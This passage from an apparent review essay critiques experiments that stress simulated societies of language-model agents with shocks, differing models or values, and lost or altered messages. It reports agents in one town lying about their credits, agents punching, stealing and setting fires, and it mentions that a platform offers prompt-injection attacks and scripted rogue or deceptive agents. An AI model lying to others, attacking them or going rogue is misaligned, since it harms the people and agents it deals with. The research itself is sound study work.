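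The documentation for the second version of AgentSociety shows an even simpler way to introduce a hurricane. Its code example runs the simulation for five hourly steps, broadcasts "Hurricane warning! Seek shelter immediately!" to the agents, and runs it for another five. Because the message includes an order as well as news, an agent that goes indoors may just be obeying, so the experiment can't show how the agent would have judged the danger for itself. The example also never announces that the storm is over, so it could measure how agents react but not how they recover.

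### A thousand dollars a month

Another experiment on the same platform does change the agents' circumstances. Piao and colleagues ran two simulations with a population modeled on Texas. After letting the economy settle, they gave every agent in one simulation an unconditional $1,000 a month from step 96 on. Over the next 24 steps, these agents spent more than those in the other simulation and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues consider this evidence that the simulation is realistic, because a basic-income trial in Texas had similar results.

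Higher spending is weak evidence, because it would follow even if no agent changed its habits. Suppose an agent always spends a fifth of the money it has each month. After n months of payments, it spends this much more per month than it otherwise would:

extra spending = $1,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

That is $200 in the first month, $893 in the tenth and $995 in the twenty-fourth. To learn how the agents responded, one would have to look at what share of their money they spent.

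The drop in depression scores is more interesting because it has no such mechanical explanation. But the scores come from a language model's answers to a questionnaire, and the model may have learned from published reports that people in basic-income trials tend to feel better. The payments continued to the end of the comparison. Stopping them after a year would show whether and how quickly spending and mood return to their earlier levels.

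### Recalling 2020 or responding to it?

The pandemic tests have a similar weakness, which is the main objection to this method. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini learned from texts written after the pandemic began. The sentence in EconAgent contains the name of the disease, the country and the month. In the training texts, these words often appear alongside accounts of mass unemployment. The model may therefore reproduce that outcome without working out what a household in the simulated economy would do.

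One reflection published by Li and colleagues fits this suspicion. The agent writes that the emergency resulted in "widespread unemployment", although the added sentence doesn't mention jobs and the sample prompt gives no unemployment rate. The agent might have taken this from accounts of 2020, or reasonably guessed that an epidemic puts people out of work.

Someone who only wants a curve that looks like 2020 can use a model that recalls what happened that year, but the model will have no outcome to recall for the next disaster. Its general knowledge, for example that people avoid crowds during an epidemic, should still carry over to new events, which is the reason to use language models in the first place. An experimenter needs to know whether the model's response changes when the news changes.

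| Change to the experiment | Expected if agents respond to the news | Expected if the model recalls 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the date March 2020 but leave out the news | No unusual change | Unemployment rises anyway |
| Announce an invented disease in an invented country | Unemployment rises more for a more dangerous disease | Little change, or the same rise whatever the danger |
| Move the emergency to 2012 and leave out the name COVID-19 | Unemployment rises in 2012 | Little change in 2012 and perhaps a rise in 2020 |
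| Reverse the sign: a cure ends a long epidemic | Unemployment falls | Unemployment rises |

The existing runs may already contain data for the first test. EconAgent's prompts include the date even when there is no news, so the undisturbed run also passes through March 2020. If the date alone makes households less willing to work, the baseline is already disturbed, and the comparison underestimates the effect of recall. The 2008 financial crisis allows the same check. The sample prompt is from February 2001, so a 20-year run that starts around then passes through 2008 with no mention of a crash. A rise in unemployment in that year, repeated across several seeds, would suggest that the agents are recalling the real crisis.

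An invented disease is not a perfect test, because the model could treat it as COVID-19 under another name. Inventing an event with different consequences would help. For example, an outbreak that affects only cattle should change what households spend on food much more than their willingness to work. If households stop working anyway, the word "outbreak" probably triggered the response.

Even agents that pass these tests might only be taking a hint. When a prompt reports an emergency and then asks about willingness to work, the model may infer that the emergency is supposed to matter. A placebo could reveal this. The experimenter would announce an emergency in a distant country with no trade or travel links, and unemployment should stay where it was. (Smaller changes in wording can also affect the results.)

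*What improves evacuations* already provides a model for such a test with hurricanes. It simulates the real storms Irma and Dorian, as well as a version of Irma that develops faster. An experimenter could give language-model agents this faster storm under an invented name. If the agents stayed home earlier because the storm came sooner, memories of the real Irma couldn't explain the timing. Recall of exact figures is less of a concern in the Dorian experiment, because ordinary texts about the hurricane are unlikely to contain daily trip counts for Columbia.

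The most direct test would use a model trained only on texts from before 2020. But changing the model can also change the economy before any news arrives. *Shachi* (2025) ran EconAgent's economy with several models, again with 100 agents over 240 months, and behavior differed between models. Li and colleagues report that EconAgent reproduces two standard patterns, in which higher unemployment goes with slower wage growth and rising unemployment goes with weaker output, but *EconAI* reports that it fails at least one of these checks. The switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini may explain the conflict. Each model therefore needs its own run without the news, and comparisons between models should use the change in unemployment that the news causes, not the unemployment rates themselves.

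## Towns that differ in their models, values or networks

A simulated society can thrive or die out depending on its inhabitants, even without an outside shock. In May 2026, the company Emergence AI published a comparison of five towns with the same rules but different language models. Two died out, two kept all their inhabitants, and one lost seven of its ten. Other researchers have varied the inhabitants' values or the network that connects them.

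### A town where energy runs out

*Emergence World* describes a town with ten agents and more than 40 places. The agents have over 120 tools, which are actions the program can carry out for them. Many work only in one place, so an agent has to walk to the town hall to vote and to the police station to file a complaint. The weather follows New York's, and the agents can read real news.

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies permanently. To recharge, it must go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements at a regular event, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. They can also ask one another for credits or steal up to ten at a time.

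The town passes laws with at least 70 per cent of the vote. That is a share of the eligible agents present, according to the paper's description of the platform, but a share of all agents according to the town's constitution. In a town of ten, a proposal passed with the proposer's automatic vote and six others. If only three agents are left, all must agree, because two out of three is only 67 per cent. A law can move credits, add a rule, create a new agent or remove an existing one.

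The prompts forbid violence but also give agents reasons to use it. Agents have to maintain their "influence", and the prompt lists punching and threatening others as ways to do so, just before warning that physical violence is criminal. One agent's role is to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary.

### Advertised shocks and the study that was published

Besides sudden scarcity, infrastructure failure and phishing, the paper lists other shocks that an experimenter can stage. An agent can go rogue and pursue its own ends, or try to deceive, impersonate or manipulate the others. Outsiders can attack individual agents through prompt injection or privacy breaches.

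The 15-day study imposes no shocks. Its five towns have the same rules, roles and starting resources, and differ only in which models run the agents, from the first day on. It therefore compares fixed conditions, and the agents themselves caused every collapse.

The paper shows the crime totals for three of the towns only as curves, so the table combines the paper's results with the numbers given in Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

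| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favor | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | Most active town, approval near 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (extinct within four days) | 183 | A few proposals, high approval | 0 |
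| GPT-5-mini | 0 (extinct after seven days) | 2 | No votes | 0 |

Crimes are completed punches, thefts and arson attacks, though the mixed town's total includes at least one threat. (Angelo writes that only Claude's town kept its whole population, but the paper also reports ten survivors for Gemini.)

These figures come from one run per town. Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the general outcome stayed the same while the numbers varied, but it doesn't publish how much they varied. The company also built the platform, picked the representative runs and labeled the outcomes. It chose cheaper models to save money, so the results are weak evidence about each developer's best model.

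The 98 per cent approval rate in Claude's town overstates how much its agents agreed, because a proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author support it, so up to three opponents may never get to vote. The town also had the most confirmed lies about credits. Emergence AI checked suspicious messages against credit records and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent there claimed to have no credits while holding some. The count somewhat exaggerates the difference from other towns, because a lie told to five agents counts five times and this town had ten agents alive for the full 15 days.

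### Two ways to die out

In Grok's town, the fighting started within hours. One agent punched another, who immediately hit back, and about an hour later a third stole the second agent's credits. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules, and the punches, threats and thefts continued until every agent was dead.

But crime alone can't explain the extinction. Grok's town and Gemini's both had about 46 crimes a day (183 in about four days and 683 in 15 days), but nobody died in Gemini's town, even though rule-breaking made up a slightly larger share of all actions there (5.3 per cent, compared with 4.6).

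Agents die when their energy runs out or when the town votes to remove them. Theft may have left some of Grok's agents unable to pay for a recharge. But at least one agent never recharged even though it held about 15 credits, and it kept announcing that its energy was at zero and asking for one credit. Some of these deaths may therefore have resulted more from agents neglecting to recharge than from violence. A list of how many credits each agent held when it died would show how common this was.

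GPT-5-mini's town died out with almost no crime. According to Angelo, the agents forgot to prioritize their own survival. They did little else either. Only 23.5 per cent of the buildings were visited by at least three of the ten agents, compared with 88 per cent in Claude's town. Nobody voted on the proposals that came up. An agent that neither competes for grants nor asks for help has only the three credits it starts with to live on.

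Emergence AI labels this town "dysfunction" and uses "collapse" only for Grok's. But it defines collapse as fewer than half of a town's agents still operating before day 15, and that definition also fits GPT-5-mini's town and the mixed town, which had three survivors.

### The replacement who never arrived

Only the mixed town tried to replace its dead. The survivors proposed a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. They then passed a protocol for welcoming Lux and a law on preserving the town's history, and two agents published a letter explaining how a fourth member would make the group more robust.

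Lux never appeared, but the town gained a small software tool named after it, which agents used three times. One agent spoke of Lux as if it existed. The population stayed at three, so the town's membership did not recover.

The agents may not be to blame for this. On this platform, an administrator, which is another language model, carries out the laws that the town passes. If the administrator recorded Lux as created without creating it, the survivors did everything the rules required. An experiment on recovery would need to check that a valid vote produces a new agent.

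### Does the company an agent keep matter?

The mixed town had two agents each on Claude and GPT-5-mini and three each on Grok and Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations. The paper compares how often each model broke the rules there and in its own town:

| Violations as a share of actions | Claude | GPT-5-mini | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town with only this model | 0% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
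| Mixed town | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Emergence AI concludes that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. The large drop for Grok supports this, but Grok's roles also changed between towns. Grok played all ten roles in its own town, including the mediator, who is supposed to create conflict. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent was the mediator, and Grok played a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. The roles can't explain everything, since the Gemini mediator committed only three violations. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would separate the effect of the population from the effect of the roles.

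Claude's increase comes from a single agent, Kade. After another agent had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. Those were its only violations in 4,122 actions. Nobody set fires in the all-Claude town, so Kade was never provoked like this there. The platform advertises a rogue agent, and adding one to that town halfway through, scripted as an arsonist, would show whether Claude's agents retaliate or respond in another way.

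### Communities with different values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, kept the model the same and varied what the agents care about. Their community, called CIVA, has 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, and three factories. A resident uses about one unit of resources a day and starts with enough for roughly a week. Each day, residents choose where to work, and each factory divides its output equally among its workers:

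output = capacity ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × (workers − 6)))

A factory runs inefficiently with few workers, and each worker's share shrinks as more join. Scarcity is part of the design from the first day. The three factories' capacities add up to 25 units, but if the capacities were equal and the 25 residents spread out evenly, the factories would produce only 16.7 units a day. Residents can also merge factories, and a single merged factory with all 25 workers would produce 24.9 units a day, just about enough.

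Residents can give resources away, pay to create new residents, or attack someone. An attack succeeds with this probability:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(victim's resources − attacker's resources))

A successful attack kills the victim and gives the attacker its resources, and a failed one has no effect. If both residents have 8 units, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of winning and ends up with 16 units if it does. Its next attack on someone with 8 units is then almost certain to succeed. These rules reward early aggression, so residents need some reason not to attack one another.

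The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. For each value, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write one prompt that emphasizes it and one that rejects it. They gave every resident the same prompt and ran each version three times. The whole project included 312 runs.

The population collapsed quickly when residents rejected benevolence or security, and it stayed low for the whole run when they emphasized power or stimulation (a taste for risk and novelty). When residents rejected tradition, the population briefly boomed and then leveled off, apparently because they accepted newcomers more readily. Conformity made almost no difference.

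The result for benevolence is not very surprising, because residents are instructed to focus on their own advantage and disregard others' well-being. When a failed attack carries no penalty, that is close to an instruction to attack. The collapse without security is more interesting, because the instructions there are to accept instability and not to put safety first, with no mention of harming anyone.

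### How many does it take?

Zhang and colleagues also gave a value prompt to only some of the residents in communities of 15. In the main text, they place the tipping point at about 25 per cent of residents for rejecting benevolence and about 75 per cent for emphasizing power. But in the appendix, they describe abrupt changes at about 50 per cent for benevolence and report that the population measure for power already approaches zero at around 50 per cent.

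The experiment can't show which is right, because Zhang and colleagues tested only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, with three runs each. The percentage is also only each resident's chance of receiving the prompt, so a community at "25 per cent" may have two residents with the prompt in one run and five in another. The results show only that the outcome gets worse somewhere in the middle of the range, and not in proportion to the number of residents with the prompt.

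In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated how large a loss a community could survive. They started communities with between 3 and 33 residents, half of them with a value prompt, and measured how the population tended to change at each size. They found two sizes at which the population neither grows nor shrinks. A community near the larger size tends to return to it, while one that falls below the smaller size tends to die out. The difference between the two sizes is the number of residents a settled community can lose before recovery becomes unlikely.

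| Half of the residents | Distance between the two sizes | Correlation of deviations from one day to the next | Days until half of a deviation has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no value prompt (nor do the others) | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

The last column is calculated from the correlations, on the assumption that a deviation shrinks by the same factor every day. The order of the four communities fits a general pattern called critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer to return to normal. But the runs lasted 100 days at most and 46 on average, too short to measure such slow recoveries reliably.

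The community becomes more fragile when its residents reject power, but emphasizing power also harms it. In the published examples, residents who reject power enforce equality so strictly that nobody has much reason to expand.

These are only predictions about shocks, because the values are fixed from the start and nobody removes residents during a run. A newly founded community of six also differs from one that has just lost 19 members, because the survivors have memories, savings and perhaps grudges. An experimenter could easily test the prediction by deleting ten residents from a settled community. An ordinary community should recover, but one where half the residents reject benevolence should not.

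Zhang and colleagues got similar patterns with a Mistral model and, for benevolence, with 100 residents. They warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

### Six agents stop cooperating

Unlike these two studies, *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) introduces a shock partway through a run. Its 40 agents form a network, and at every step each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbors. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

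Each agent has a propensity to cooperate, between 0 and 1. A language model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, recommends an action, and a second prompt has the model check this advice. The advice influences the agent's next move directly, and it also enters a formula that updates the propensity:

new propensity = (1 − γ) × old propensity + γ × (0.40 × imitation + 0.35 × reward + 0.25 × advice)

The learning rate γ averages 0.15. Imitation moves an agent towards its neighbors' average if they earn more than it does. The reward term rises with the points the agent earns per neighbor.

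At step 30 of 50, the program picks six of the 40 agents (15 per cent) at random and sets their propensity to zero. Unlike the scripted defectors who join Ng and Shen's barter market in waves, these agents can return to cooperating.

De Curtò and de Zarzà compared small-world, scale-free and random networks. In a small-world network, most of an agent's neighbors are also linked to one another, and a few links reach more distant agents. In a scale-free network, a few agents, called hubs, have many links, and most agents have few. In a random network, agents are linked by chance.

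| Share of agents cooperating | Small-world | Random | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the shock (steps 25–29) | 68% | 68% | 68.5% |
| Lowest point afterwards | 45% | 42.5% | 35% |
| Last ten steps | 59.5% | 54.8% | 46% |
| Reported recovery time | 8 steps | 13 steps | 1 step |

Cooperation was almost the same in all three networks before the shock and held up best in the small-world one. De Curtò and de Zarzà suggest that cooperators in closely connected groups protect one another from defectors. This is plausible and agrees with older theory, but the comparison uses a single seed. Chance matters most in the scale-free network, where the best-connected agent has 17 neighbors and many agents have three or fewer. The result there could depend heavily on whether the six shocked agents include a hub.

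### Eight steps to what?

The recovery times are misleading, as de Curtò and de Zarzà partly acknowledge. They count a population as recovered at the first step in which cooperation comes within five percentage points of its level just before the shock. Cooperation in the scale-free network came that close once, right after the shock, and then declined further. Cooperation typically varies by about eight points between steps, so a population can meet the criterion by chance. The paper also lists two recovery times for the small-world network with 40 agents, eight steps in one table and one step in another, for the same seed and settings.

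A better baseline is a run with the same seed and no shock, in which cooperation in the small-world network averaged 73.9 per cent over the last 20 of 80 steps. The shocked population ended at 59.5 per cent, about 0.8 times that level. This suggests a partial recovery, though the ratio is approximate because the two runs differ in length.

The formula is also the main reason the shocked agents return to cooperating. If an agent with a propensity of zero defects while 60 per cent of its neighbors cooperate, it earns an average of 3.4 points per neighbor. This is more than its neighbors earn, so imitation has practically no effect. The reward term raises the propensity to cooperate after any high income, even income earned by defecting, and here it adds about 0.040 in one step. The language model's advice to cooperate, with average trust and confidence, adds about 0.009, which is less than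 a fifth of the total increase.

De Curtò and de Zarzà also removed the formula and let the model's advice alone set the propensity. With the main seed, cooperation dropped only from 55 to 50 per cent after the shock and was at 52.5 per cent two steps later. They interpret this as a failure to respond, but it looks more like good resistance to the shock, although at a lower level of cooperation. The formula produced higher peaks and more movement, but over ten seeds the two versions ended almost equal, at 60.8 per cent with the formula and 59.6 per cent without it.

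The choice of model mattered more. With the formula in place, populations advised by Llama ended at 60.3 per cent cooperation and those advised by Hermes-4-70B at 57.3 per cent, while those advised by DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B both ended at 33.8 per cent. The paper states that all four models beat the best simple averaging rule without a language model, but that rule reached 49.5 per cent, which is higher than the DeepSeek and Qwen results. Agents that chose at random also did better than those two, cooperating 49.3 per cent of the time.

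### Larger and repeated shocks

The main experiments stop at 15 per cent of the agents, but de Curtò and de Zarzà also tried larger shocks in the small-world network, again with one seed:

| Agents shocked | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 15%, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the last ten steps | 67.5% | 60.3% | 51.3% | 32.3% | 19.8% | 22.2% |

Populations with shocks of 30 per cent or more didn't return to their earlier level in the 20 steps that remained. A tipping point may explain this. In separate runs without shocks, populations that started with an average propensity of 0.25 ended at about 40 per cent cooperation, while those that started at 0.40 ended at 69 per cent, so the tipping point lies somewhere between those starting values. Just before the shock, the average propensity was probably about 0.58. A 15 per cent shock would lower it to 0.49, well above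 that range. A 30 per cent shock would lower it to 0.40, the upper edge of the range, and a 50 per cent shock to 0.29, where the population may no longer recover.

De Curtò and de Zarzà found that five shocks of 15 per cent left less cooperation than one of 50 per cent, and they conclude that repeated shocks do more damage than a single large one. But the five shocks add up to 75 per cent, and a single shock of that size did slightly more damage. The last of the five shocks also comes at step 40, immediately before the ten steps that the result measures, whereas the single shock leaves 20 steps to recover. A fair comparison would give both populations the same number of steps after the last shock.

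Larger populations seemed to recover more slowly. With 60 agents, cooperation returned to within five points of its earlier level after five steps, but with 80 it hadn't done so when the run ended. De Curtò and de Zarzà point out that 15 per cent of 80 agents is twelve, compared with six in a population of 40. But those twelve also have twice as many others around them, so the number alone is a weak explanation. The final levels were close (59.8 per cent with 40 agents, 61.7 with 60 and 56.6 with 80), and with one run per size, the difference in recovery time could easily be chance.

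## Silenced, lost and altered messages

Agents in most of these societies receive every message that others send them. An experimenter can remove the channel, drop some messages, deliver messages late or change their content, and these four interventions are easy to confuse.

### One quota, five fishers

Suppose a bad month leaves the lake with 60 tons of fish. The largest safe catch is now 30 tons, so four fishers agree that all five should cut their catch from 10 tons each to 6. The table shows what happens if those four keep to the agreement and the fifth follows whatever it has heard. In the last row, nobody can talk, and all five keep catching 10 tons each.

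| What happens to the message | Fifth fisher's catch | Total catch | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| It gets lost, and the fifth fisher notices and skips a month | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| It gets lost, and the fifth fisher doesn't notice | 10 | 34 | 52 |
| It is late, and last month's quota arrives in its place | 10 | 34 | 52 |
| An error turns 6 tons into 16 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
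| There is no channel | 10 | 50 | 20 |

When an expected monthly message doesn't arrive, a fisher has reason to be careful and can ask the others to repeat themselves. An outdated message is harder to notice because it looks normal and was correct when a neighbor wrote it. If last month's quota of 6 tons each arrives when the lake holds 52 tons and the safe share has fallen to 5.2, five fishers who follow it will shrink the stock further.

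Removing the communication channel protects agents from misleading messages but also stops them from proposing a quota. The fishers in GovSim can see the fish stock, so a capable one could work out the safe share alone, but it wouldn't know whether the others had done the same.

When messages can get lost, a sender also can't be sure that its message arrived. A fisher that will cut its catch only if the others do needs a confirmation, but the confirmation can get lost too, and so can the reply to it. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025), which describes a team of lunar rovers, notes that coordination is impossible in general if the channel may drop any message. The fishers are slightly better off because each can cut its catch without waiting for an answer, though it risks being the only one to do so.

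### The fishery without discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion from GovSim for the four models that had saved the resource in more than a tenth of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. In one passage they report that communication reduced over-usage by 21 per cent, and in another that agents without it overused the resource by 22 per cent. They do not specify whether these figures are relative changes or differences in percentage points. With discussion, the four models' over-usage averaged about 24 per cent. Without it, the average would be about 29 per cent if the change is relative, or about 46 per cent if it is in percentage points.

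The researchers also had GPT-4-turbo sort the fishers' remarks into types. Negotiation made up 62 per cent of the talk according to the paper's introduction, but 54 per cent according to its detailed results, where sharing information made up 45 per cent. Excuses and punishments together made up only 1 per cent. The sorting is approximate, since one researcher agreed with the model's more detailed labels on 72 of 100 remarks. Still, the fishers spent much of their time discussing limits, unlike the players in the apple game, who mostly described their surroundings.

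In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the game in which five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could see the stock and everyone's past catches but couldn't exchange messages. They compared several sets of instructions for how to reason before each catch, with 50 games per scenario. "Survival" here is the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, not the share of runs that reached the end.

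| Instructions to each agent | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict what the others will do, then respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reject any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention | 84.2% | 49.7% | 43.7% |
| Work out from the task and your role how to divide the resource | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Telling agents to predict what the others would do helped in the fishery but hardly at all elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent who expects the others to harvest a lot has a reason to harvest first. Agents with the simplest instructions often calculated correctly that half of the resource would grow back, but then each asked for that whole half without accounting for the others.

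The best instructions tell agents to divide a contested resource into shares, which leaves them much less to settle by discussion. These instructions also suit groups of identical copies, which tend to choose the same division. Hiding the others' past catches from these agents made no significant difference. But in longer games, many of their runs ended when they divided the whole stock in a single round instead of the half they could safely take.

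These figures don't show how much harm silence does, because the study has no comparison group that could talk. In both studies the channel is missing from the start, so neither tests the effect of losing messages.

### Delayed reactions between two players

No published experiment seems to have dropped a fixed share of messages in an economy or society of language-model agents, although the field is growing fast and one may have been overlooked. The closest experiment on delayed messages involves only two agents.

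In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each agent could switch between cooperating and defecting every second, but a switch took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay. Each condition had ten trials, with GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.

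Mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. With a moderate delay, an agent could defect and benefit for a while before the other responded. One agent mistook the delay for patience and defected again, reasoning that "They didn't retaliate against my defection". Nishimoto and colleagues think cooperation recovered at longer delays because the players had fewer chances to retaliate against each other in turn.

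The length of the trial may explain part of that recovery. With a delay of 20 seconds, an agent's decision to defect at second 10 takes effect at second 30, and the other agent's response takes effect at second 50 at the earliest. That leaves hardly any time for a second exchange before the trial ends. Trials of several minutes would show whether cooperation survives long delays. The agents' personality descriptions also made them highly agreeable, and agents with other personalities might return to cooperation less readily.

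In the lake, a similar delay would hide a fisher's large catch from the others for a month or two. A late quota would instead leave the fishers without an agreement on how much to catch.

### One missing message in a team

Experiments with teams that solve tasks come closer to controlled message loss. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages in small teams working on 100 tasks, such as fixing software or finding information on a website. In each disturbed run of the main experiment, the program picked one stage of the work and dropped, delayed, shortened or altered the message there, or replaced it with an outdated one. The researchers didn't impose a loss rate. About 80 per cent of the 15,882 disturbed runs failed.

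The harm depended on whether the team could get the information again. In one set of website tasks, a worker read tables from the site and then passed on its findings. When a table was lost on the way to the team, the worker could often look it up again. In 82 of 110 such runs with one of the models, the team received another table later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the findings were lost at the end, teams with only one route for passing them on failed every time.

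Teams with a second route succeeded in 53.0 per cent of all disturbed runs, compared with about 3 per cent for the two other team structures. This gap reflects the experiment's design as much as the teams, since the second route carries a copy made before the fault strikes. When the fault came earlier and affected both routes, the advantage disappeared. Changing the language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, whereas adding the second route rescued 19 to 27 per cent.

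Zhou and colleagues also recorded how often a run failed without immediate warning. In separate experiments, they tested two remedies. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the content is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

| Fault | Failures without immediate warning | Success without → with remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Message never arrives | 0–2.3% | 0 → 100% |
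| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% | 55.6 → 100% |
| Content is altered | 26.3% | 50.0 → 100% |
| Outdated message arrives | 10.0% | Already 100% |

This supports the distinction in the fishing example, because teams nearly always noticed a missing message but often accepted an incomplete one. Some of those failures depend on strict scoring. In one published case, the team's answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the supporting evidence was incomplete. Outdated messages caused fewer silent failures than the fishing example suggests, possibly because messages in this system carry a version and a time, which fishers in a conversation would have to add themselves.

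Repeating a message helps only if the new copy avoids the fault, and resending altered information repeats the error. In a further test, the remedies worked in all 18 runs in which the fault affected only the original message, but in none in which it also affected the replacement.

### Errors in a set share of messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) control the rate of alteration in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. Their program lets them set what share of one agent's messages to corrupt and how much of each message to change. By default, it corrupts every message from that agent and rewrites a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. The teams had two to five members and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models.

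These injected errors lowered the average score by 12.1 points out of 100 with GPT-3.5 and 11.3 with GPT-4o. Corrupting a larger share of the messages did more damage than putting more errors into each one. Combining an instruction to challenge what others say with an extra agent that corrects messages recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable teams.

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical teams coped best, whereas in Zhou's study they did about as badly as teams arranged in a chain. In Huang's hierarchies, a senior agent compares several answers, while Zhou's supervisor gets its evidence from a single worker. Both results suggest that a second source of information matters more than the shape of the organization.

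The same idea helps when agents have to agree on a number. Classical theory guarantees that a method for reaching agreement exists if the group is large enough:

N ≥ 3B + 1

N is the number of agents and B is the number that may send false values, so five fishers could cope with one liar but not two. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents often fail to agree even when this condition holds, and that filtering the values they receive restores agreement when everyone can talk to everyone. Filters of this type discard extreme values. A fisher who hears quotas of 6, 6, 6 and 16 tons would drop the 16 and one of the 6s, and settle on 6. The filter needs several independent messages, so it couldn't correct a quota that only one neighbor had sent.

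### Random loss and small delays

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tests how independent message losses, bursts of losses and false reports affect teams of language-model agents that defend a perimeter against intruders. It pairs games with and without these disturbances across 30 seeds. In one comparison, independent losses raised the rate of successful intrusions by 3 percentage points for teams that decide by consensus (95 per cent confidence interval −12 to +19). In another, bursts of losses raised the rate by 10 points (−6 to +26). Both intervals include no effect as well as substantial harm, so 30 pairs can be too few to distinguish between them.

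The effect of delaying a single message is hard to measure for a similar reason. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The work took 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must account for most of the average. Such runs can also occur by chance. The experiment did not measure the quality of the software.

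Some groups fail even when every message arrives intact. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none of them had a stake in the choice. The agents often failed even with no hostile member, mostly because they ran out of time or stopped converging, and larger groups did worse. *CypherMAS* (2026) tests message passing through networks of up to 25 agents. No message is lost or late, yet success declines as the longest path through the network grows. Any experiment on message loss therefore needs a baseline run without losses.

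### A message-loss experiment in the lake

The fishery could fill this gap with few changes. Five fishers would share the lake normally for three months. The program would then drop 0, 10, 30 or 50 per cent of their messages in months four to six, and deliver all of them again from month seven. Because the fishers talk after each month's catch, the losses could affect catches in months five to seven, leaving months eight to twelve to observe recovery.

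Everyone in GovSim hears each remark, so the program should decide separately for each of the four listeners whether the remark arrives. If a listener misses a remark, the program must also keep it out of that listener's memory, and the sender shouldn't learn of the loss. The mayor's report of the catches should always get through, because otherwise the fishers would lose two kinds of information at once. The table shows the probability that all four listeners learn of a new quota.

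| Share of messages dropped | Someone states the quota once | Someone states it three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 24% | 90% |
| 50% | 6% | 59% |

The experimenter should fix the actual loss rate, not one that rises with traffic. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which simulates agents searching together, uses this rule:

chance of loss = 1 − (1 − base rate)ⁿ

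Here n is the number of agents sending at once. With five senders, a base loss rate of 10 per cent becomes an actual loss rate of 41 per cent. That is realistic for a crowded radio channel, but in the lake it would mix the effect of losing messages with the effect of talking more.

Losing messages may have no effect, because fishers who have settled on 10 tons each can remember the quota for three months. A second set of runs should therefore give them something to discuss, for example by killing half of the remaining fish after the catch in month four. If they had been taking 10 tons each, keeping to that quota would then empty the lake in month five. These runs need their own baseline without message loss.

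Survival alone would need many runs. To detect a fall from 90 to 60 per cent with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, a standard approximation gives about 32 runs per condition. Saving each lake after month three and continuing it under all four loss rates, as Wang and colleagues did with their second-hand market, would make the comparison more precise. The main measures would be:

- the resistance and recovery of the fish stock, measured against the matching run without losses
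- each fisher's catch compared with the safe share, and how far the five catches differ
- the quota that each fisher believes is in force, from a private question that stays out of its memory
- how often fishers notice a gap, ask for a repetition or restate the quota unasked
- survival, total catch and equality at the end of month twelve

One more condition at 30 per cent would test whether fishers are more careful when they know a message was lost. Whenever the program drops a message, it would tell the listener whose message didn't arrive, without revealing the content. If these fishers catch less than those who lose the same messages without being told, the warning alone protects the lake.

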